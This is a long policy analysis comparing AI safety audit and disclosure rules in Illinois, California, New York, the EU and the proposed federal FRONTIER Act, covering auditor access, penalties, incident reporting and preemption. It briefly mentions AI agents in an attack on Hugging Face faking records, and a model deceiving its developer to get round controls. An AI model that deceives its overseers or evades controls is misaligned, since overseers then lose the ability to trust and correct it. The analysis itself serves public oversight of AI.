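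The public-records exemption also covers incident reports and reports on internal use. Lawmakers apparently meant it to cover reports by employees too, but the clause cites Section 30 instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower provisions. Someone seeking an employee's report could try to use this apparent drafting error to argue that the report isn't exempt.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the largest first fine, or more. A company that skipped an audit might therefore pay no more for a first violation than it saved. For the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Repeated violations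 would cost more, and bad publicity might add to the cost.

The penalty clause covers a failure to have the required audit but does not separately mention a refusal to show the auditor a document. To penalize a refusal, the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without that document was not the audit the Act requires. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

### Reports on internal use and incidents

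Every three months, a large developer must also send the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, whether or not it releases them. The developer can specify another reasonable schedule in writing, though the Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether the agency has to agree. Officials must limit access to the summaries to people with a specific need to know.

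This duty fills a gap in the public transparency reports, which developers publish when they make a model available to outsiders. A model that only staff use would not trigger a report, even if it wrote much of the company's code or ran its experiments.

The agency receives a summary and has no express right to the full assessment. The word "any" also suggests that a company with no new assessment would have nothing to send. Sending nothing will be harder to justify from 2028, when the framework must explain how the company assesses the risks of internal use. From then, the auditor will be able to compare the summaries with the full assessments, because the duty to send summaries is also part of Section 10. This may be one of the audit's most useful functions, since no member of the public can make that comparison.

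Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition includes deaths or injuries after theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

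These rules could leave out incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, a computer intrusion with no reported injuries. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' deception met the last part of the definition, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' small-scale faking of records was enough.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law to require developers to report on their internal use of AI. Large developers must send summaries of this use every three months or on another reasonable timetable, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They can submit them confidentially through the portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

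According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and replaced them with these confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to the analysis, but they must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

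The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, along with the role of any third-party evaluators. But the law does not require them to use one. A company that relied entirely on its own staff could comply by saying so.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law and does not require audits. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the internal-use summaries, also every three months unless it agrees to a developer's request for another schedule.

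The New York office can make rules, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. The Illinois Act grants no comparable general power. New York could therefore require fuller information without new legislation, though a power over reporting and publication does not clearly extend to requiring an audit.

| State | To an auditor | To the regulator | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
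| Illinois (most duties from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Redacted audit report; internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework; reports on released models; audit summary and redacted audit report |
| California (from 2026) | Nothing required | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Framework; reports on released models |
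| New York (from 2027) | Nothing required | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework; reports on released models |

The public documents can contain redactions in all three states. Each state also plans annual reports on incidents that don't identify the companies involved, so the public should eventually learn something about the number and type of incidents.

An audit in Illinois could still matter in California and New York, whose own laws require no audit. DLA Piper notes that state disclosure rules can have national effects because anyone can read the published documents. All three states can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If an Illinois auditor reported such a failure, officials in the other two states would have a reason to investigate.

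Illinois will let a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires substantially equivalent audits. Wilson Sonsini notes that the corresponding clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

### How the audit clause became law

In August 2024, two years before Illinois, California's legislature passed an audit requirement in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which had drawn criticism for what the law firm Fisher Phillips calls heavy-handed mandates. The following year, the legislature passed SB 53, which requires disclosure but not an audit, by 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly.

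An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also contained an audit clause. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes its removal to months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that language from California's law replaced much of the text. California's law had no audit clause, which may also explain the removal. The two explanations could both be right, since companies that operate nationwide have good reason to want matching rules.

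Illinois lawmakers had proposed audits in other bills, including HB 3506 and *HB4705*, which also covers chatbots. SB 315's full audit clause is in *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May. The Senate passed the bill two days later, and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill had broad support from both parties.

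Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and a federal challenge remains possible. Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

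The industry groups mainly objected that the audit requirement came too early, because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this objection weak, arguing that the 2028 start leaves time to prepare, that the law will encourage people to develop audit methods, and that checking a company against its own framework is a fairly modest task.

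The last point is the most persuasive, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without first deciding how much danger is acceptable. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would expose some practical problems early. But the Act makes no one responsible for writing the missing audit standards. The NYU centre suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Without it, the first auditors will have to work out the standard themselves, with clients who can replace them the following year.

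## What must AI developers and online platforms show under EU law?

The European Union relies mainly on a regulator, while Illinois relies on a private auditor. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can demand a developer's risk documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Act does not require developers to hire an auditor, although a voluntary code of practice commits developers who sign it to outside evaluation. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and is the nearest working precedent for the Illinois audit.

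### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest rules for developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks.

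artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the four main duties. Developers must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods and document their attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

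These duties include a standard that the safeguards themselves must meet, while the Illinois Act mostly leaves that standard to the developer's own framework. In the invented virus-test case, the Commission could argue that testing an old version without a search tool fell short of the state of the art, even if the company had followed its framework.

The Act is weaker on internal use than the three American state laws, which do cover it. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission may hear about a model before its release, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its help page for the Act. But a company that never released a model, and used it only to write code or run experiments, could argue that Article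 55 did not apply.

### Access to documents and models

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets European Commission officials request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information the officials need to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. In the virus-test case, officials who asked for every run would be entitled to the score of 66, and the company would risk a fine if it left that score out. But officials would have to think to ask for every run, and Article 91 does not mention interviews.

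The AI Office has wider powers over some products built on a model. According to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, the office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system made by the same company as the underlying model. In an investigation of a chatbot, it could therefore interview some of the staff who worked on the model, but only about the subject of that investigation.

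The AI Office can also evaluate a model directly if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The main trigger for a risk investigation is a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can require access to the model, including its source code.

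Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can request a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from a company, along with access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can also request every level of access to the model that employees have, and it can require the company to switch off logs that would let it follow the evaluators' tests.

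On paper, this is deeper access to a model than reviewers have had by consent. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the main model. But the regulation covers only access to models, so officials who wanted a safety team's messages would have to request them under Article 91.

The Commission also chooses the experts, so they don't depend on the developer for their next invitation. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such ties, but METR and Apollo Research, which both have agreements with developers, would have to explain theirs.

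A developer that refuses the Commission can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with €500 million in turnover, roughly the smallest that Illinois will require to have an audit, the maximum is €15 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The AI Office can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. If there is a threat of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

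### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information without obstructing enforcement. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this balance favours companies because regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality.

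The criticism is more convincing about publication than about the Commission's own access. Article 55 requires officials to treat whatever they obtain as confidential, "including trade secrets", which implies that a developer can't refuse to hand over a document simply because it contains a trade secret. The implementing regulation, adopted a year after the post, also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A developer could still delay access by disputing whether officials needed each document.

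The public receives much less. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Authorities receive technical documentation, companies that build on a model receive what they need to integrate it, and the public receives a summary of the training content, which does not include the results of safety tests. In the virus-test case, the Commission might learn of the 66 and force a retest without customers hearing about it.

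### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for new models did. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which it still describes as its first tool of choice. Developers seem to tell the Commission some things early. According to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew.

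By 26 August, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on security, and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data. She also confirmed in the same remarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

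The security questions covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they monitor models after release, and what independent external evaluations they arrange. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how to carry out such evaluations, because the models had become so difficult to assess.

A Commission spokesman said these requests come before any formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal talks may be efficient, but they make officials more dependent on what the company chooses to bring up.

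Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to request information as the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable facts about the models. The office also needs people who can interpret those facts. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. That is about four for each company that received the security questions. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, but it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

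Insiders could help officials decide what to investigate. People who work with AI developers and suspect a violation can report it through the AI Office's secure tool. The engineer in the virus-test case could use it to tell officials about the second run, and the officials could then request the record.

### The Code of Practice and its Model Report

Article 55 gives little detail on how a developer should assess a risk or present the result. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, supplies much of this detail in its Safety and Security chapter. Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55 until a formal European standard replaces it. Developers that don't sign the Code must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

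Signatories write a safety framework, much like those in the American laws, and a Model Report for each covered model. They must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the EU market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. Developers must update the report if they have reason to think their case for release no longer holds, and must usually update it at least every six months for their most capable models.

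| Part of the Model Report | What the developer supplies | What it could show in the virus-test case |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How the model works, how the company trained it, its expected uses and its versions | That customers would use a later version, with a search tool |
| Reasons for release | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would undermine that argument, and how the company decided | Whether the manager's view of the second run influenced the decision |
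| Evidence | Risk estimates, test results, safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | The version behind the score of 54, and some of its answers |
| Outside reports | Available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or reasons for having no external evaluator | Whether anyone outside the company had tried the final version |
| Changes in risk | Developments that have materially altered the risks | Whether the search tool had made the model more dangerous |

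The Model Report shows the AI Office more of the risk file than the redacted audit report shows officials in Illinois. It also arrives at about the time of release, when officials can still limit the damage from a bad decision. But the developer writes the report, and a company that dismissed the second run as informal might leave that run out. Random samples from the first run would not reveal the omission.

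Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. Customers may therefore learn little more from the published version than from a system card.

The Code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't secure a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

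Evaluators who do take part should receive adequate access, for instance to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That would let them repeat the virus test under better conditions than an ordinary customer could. It wouldn't entitle them to read the company's decision records, because their role under the Code is to test the model, not to audit the company. The developer also selects the evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the AI Office was still seeking expert advice on how independent and how well qualified evaluators should be.

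The second exception gives companies some room to avoid outside evaluation, since a company that starts looking late or offers poor terms may well find no evaluator. To limit this, the Code requires companies to start looking early and to justify the absence of an evaluator in the Model Report. How strict the rule is in practice will depend on whether the AI Office challenges weak justifications.

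Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and the European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta declined, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list. These three companies must still comply with the Act if they offer covered models in the EU, but they haven't promised a Model Report, so officials may have to request equivalent evidence piece by piece.

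### Audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments cover the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

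The Commission had already used this law to seek internal documents on AI risk, more than two years before the first requests under the AI Act. In early 2024, it sent questions on generative AI to eight platforms and search engines, including Bing, Instagram and X. It asked for internal documents on how they had reviewed and reduced risks such as deepfakes and false information about voting, according to Fast Company's *Europe—worried about AI risks like deepfakes and hallucinations—still has questions*.

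Article 37 also requires each platform to pay an independent organisation to check, at least once a year, whether it complied with the Act's main duties and with any codes of conduct it has joined. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral and written questions. In the virus-test case, an auditor with these rights could ask the engineer what had happened even if she had never written it down.

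The auditor must not sell the platform other services on the same subject in the year before or the year after the audit. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as developers will in Illinois.

Article 35 requires platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, so an auditor checking compliance with it must also judge whether those measures work. An Illinois auditor need not make that judgment.

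The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend ways to comply and a timetable. The platform then has a month to say what it will do, and must justify any decision not to follow a recommendation. If the auditor can't examine something or can't reach an opinion, it must explain why.

Under Article 42, the platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the results of its risk assessment, its safeguards and its response to the auditor. It may cut confidential information and details that could weaken security or harm users, but it must send the full versions to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for the cuts. Officials can therefore check every cut, which Illinois officials have no clear right to do.

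The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, more than a year after the duties began for the first platforms. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and X hired FTI Consulting.

Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same opinion as a platform that fails twenty. If an auditor declines to reach a conclusion, that does not mean the platform complied. To judge a platform's compliance, readers need to look at the findings on each duty and the evidence behind them.

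Even a full count of those findings would not show how good the audits were, because many negative conclusions could reflect strict auditors or careless platforms, and many positive ones good conduct or shallow checks. Someone would have to test the auditors' conclusions against separate evidence, as the investigators at OpenAI did. The Digital Services Act is therefore a better precedent for how to write an audit duty than for what such a duty achieves.

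### From platforms to AI developers

Outsiders can observe much of what a platform does. Researchers can collect posts, track what the platform recommends and compare their findings with the company's risk assessment, and the Digital Services Act gives some of them a right to data. Nobody outside an AI company can observe an unreleased model or a test the company never reported. Outsiders would therefore learn more from an audit of an AI company than from an audit of a platform, but they would have fewer ways to notice if it was done poorly.

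AI auditors can measure some risks more easily than platform auditors can. An auditor can rarely isolate a platform's influence on an election, because it depends on millions of people and on events elsewhere. The auditor in the virus-test case could run the same questions on the final version and compare the scores. Judging what a score of 66 implies for real weapons would still require biologists as well as people who know how to check a company's controls.

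Timing is a bigger obstacle. A platform remains broadly the same service between annual audits, but frontier developers release major models every few months, so an annual report could describe a model that the company had already replaced twice. The Code handles this better by tying the Model Report to each model's release. A workable audit duty might combine an annual check of the company's procedures with a shorter review of each major release.

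Enforcement can be even slower. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, in December 2025. Developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. Officials can keep a model off the market in urgent cases, which partly addresses this problem if they learn of the danger early enough.

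European regulators also require medical devices above the lowest risk classes to pass an outside assessment before sale, but neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act requires an auditor to approve a frontier model before its release. A platform auditor reports on conduct that has already affected the public. An AI auditor on the same timetable might not find the untested search tool until customers had been using it for months.

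The platform rules on access and redaction would be easier to apply to AI, because they don't depend on the kind of risk. A legislature could give AI auditors the right to enter premises and question staff, and entitle regulators to the unredacted report and the reasons for each redaction. Illinois could adopt both rules without deciding how to measure a model's danger.

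## What would the federal bill and other proposals add?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give AI auditors the right to question staff and let federal officials read some audit reports in full. It would also go further than Illinois by requiring the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed auditor, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, and one of its two authors was rewriting it. California was considering a similar system.

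### Three tiers of developer

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered research funding, teacher training and workforce programmes, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft and introduced its rules on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

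The bill keeps the usual threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending, including that of affiliates, over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on released models; incident reports |
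| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; internal-use summaries |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing adequacy assessment by an IVO |

A start-up that has spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would need an auditor under this bill, but not under the Illinois Act, which uses only a revenue test. However, a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a tier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a company could therefore spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and stay out of the top tier. With no revenue, it would also fall outside the middle tier and have to provide only the basic reports.

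A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. King considers it a mistake to rule out lowering the computing power threshold, because better algorithms may let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

### The compliance audit

Within a year of the federal bill's enactment, large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework and hire a third party to check every year whether they follow it. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act, including the ban on financial ties and the developer's right to restrict note-taking and copying. But the federal auditor could ask for "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, so in the invented virus-test case it could interview the engineer.

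The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Illinois has almost no such requirements. A federal rule could, for instance, require a company to test the final version of a model with every tool its users will have.

The federal audit would be narrower than the Illinois one, however, because the auditor would check only compliance with the framework. The auditor would not have to compare the summaries a company sends to the government with the full assessments behind them.

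Two clauses on officials' access to the audit report are hard to reconcile. One gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted copy on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The second clause seems to cover the audit report, in which case the Commerce Department would get the full text and the Justice Department only the redacted copy.

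Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that went 100 days without an auditor could owe $100 million, far more than the Illinois Act allows.

The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly, to include any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not it hurts anyone. OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside this definition, though the bill leaves "loss of control" undefined. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in Illinois.

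### Licensed verifiers

To obtain a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining how it would measure risk, keep its tests up to date, and recommend and check corrections. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one that could take on a client. Because the licensing rules may take 180 days, this duty might not take effect until eighteen months or more after enactment, and it would never take effect if no organisation qualified.

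Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to promptly give an IVO access to any unredacted records, staff and systems it requested that were reasonably necessary for its work. Any security rules the developer imposed would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on its work. On paper, this access exceeds AAL-2 and approaches AAL-3, the level at which an auditor can examine any decision or relevant employee.

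The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether they were adequate. The Under Secretary would receive that opinion within 30 days of the original report.

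If an IVO concludes that one of its earlier favourable findings no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in response to an imminent risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new evidence. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

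The bill is much weaker for less urgent dangers. A developer must answer the IVO's recommendations, but no clause clearly requires it to carry them out. It could reply that it planned to change nothing, and the IVO would record its disagreement. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may not apply to developers. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

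Within 30 days of receiving a regular assessment report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction they thought too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the full text in private. Researchers, journalists and the IVO could not request a review. The procedure would not cover the compliance audits of large developers.

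These disputes would mainly affect the public, since the Under Secretary would already have the IVO's full report. That is a clear improvement on Illinois, where officials may see only the redacted version.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability and size of both.

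In its simplest form, this test compares a model's expected benefit with the expected loss from a catastrophe. A model passes if B > p × L, where B is its expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss the catastrophe would cause. For example, a hypothetical model might be expected to bring $30 billion in benefits over a year but be capable of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass if the chance of that disaster were 1%, because the expected loss would be $10 billion, but fail at 5%, when the expected loss would be $50 billion.

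Nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe from a 5% risk. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires from long records of past fires, but AI has caused no comparable series of catastrophes. An IVO could test whether a model can break into a network and how well the safeguards stop it from doing so, but it would still have to guess how many capable people want to misuse the model and what they would do with it.

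The benefits are also uncertain, and the bill does not specify whose benefits count. A developer's shareholders may gain most from a model while people outside the company bear most of the risk. If a rival already sells something similar, it is unclear whether the IVO should count the model's whole value or only what it adds beyond the rival's product. The IVO would also need a way to weigh financial benefits against possible deaths.

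The comparison would also be uneven, because the IVO would weigh all of a model's anticipated benefits but only those harms that meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe. It would not count a single cyberattack that caused $900 million of damage and injured nobody, because the bill's threshold for damage is $1 billion.

The test could also excuse a developer for skipping a cheap precaution. If the developer of the $30 billion model could halve a 1% risk by spending $50 million on better monitoring, the expected loss would fall by $5 billion, a hundred times the cost. But the model already passes without the monitoring, so the IVO would have no grounds for calling it necessary. A rule that required every precaution worth its cost would require the monitoring.

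The Under Secretary could reduce some of these problems by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Until then, two licensed IVOs might assess the same company by different methods and disagree, and the company would choose which one to hire. Under the test, someone outside the company would still have to decide whether a risk is acceptable, whereas the Illinois Act leaves that decision to the developer.

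### Regulatory markets

The IVO system draws on "regulatory markets", an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic put forward in April 2023. As King summarises it, the government sets the objectives, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving them. The idea is meant to address a shortage of government expertise. Officials decide how much risk the public should bear, which is a political question, and specialists choose the tests, which they can change faster than a legislature can change a law.

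In the FRONTIER Act, the objective is the benefit-and-risk test, and the IVOs compete with different plans. An important difference from the original idea is that IVOs mostly make recommendations, whereas private regulators would set requirements for their clients.

Competition will improve the work only if bad regulators lose business. King expects developers to avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, but they might also avoid one with a reputation for being strict. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard. An IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored, which gives it a strong reason to put its criticisms in writing.

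But the government would have to notice the failure. A car safety regulator can compare crash rates every year. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could have a perfect record for a decade before one happened. Fathom says the market will hold verifiers accountable for "real-world outcomes", which is hard to do when the relevant outcome has never happened. Officials would therefore need to repeat some of the IVOs' tests themselves. The June draft gave CAISI, the federal testing centre, a part in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act does neither, and King urges Congress to fund the centre separately.

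### What would happen to state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. This is called preemption. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate the people and companies that use AI.

"New" could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, or any that go beyond federal law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. On that reading, the Illinois audit duty would lapse, perhaps before anyone had completed an audit. The preemption clause also has no delayed start, although federal frameworks and audits would not be due for a year. Developers could therefore spend up to a year without a state or federal framework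 or audit duty.

The June draft would have gone further by preempting state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption clause would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the clause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They feared that technology companies would use it in court to get other state measures struck down.

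The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, narrowed the subjects of preemption but dropped the time limit, so it would preempt state laws indefinitely. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and one of the signatories, objected on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to indefinite preemption.

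At the same event, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the Illinois law, argued that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting rules, which would burden small firms in particular. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three existing state laws are very similar and place their heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. The argument would be stronger if a dozen more states passed their own versions.

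Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. It may not be obvious which laws qualify. For example, an Illinois auditor must check more documents than a federal compliance auditor would, but the federal auditor could question staff.

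### Support and prospects

Some critics of the draft came to support the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", according to King, but described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent organisations to assess whether safety measures are adequate, but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind. The endorsement matters because OpenAI would be among the companies paying for the assessments, but it could still oppose the bill's penalties or emergency powers.

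Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. By 1 December, the bill's future depended on the next Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both houses. Bills not passed by then expire. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

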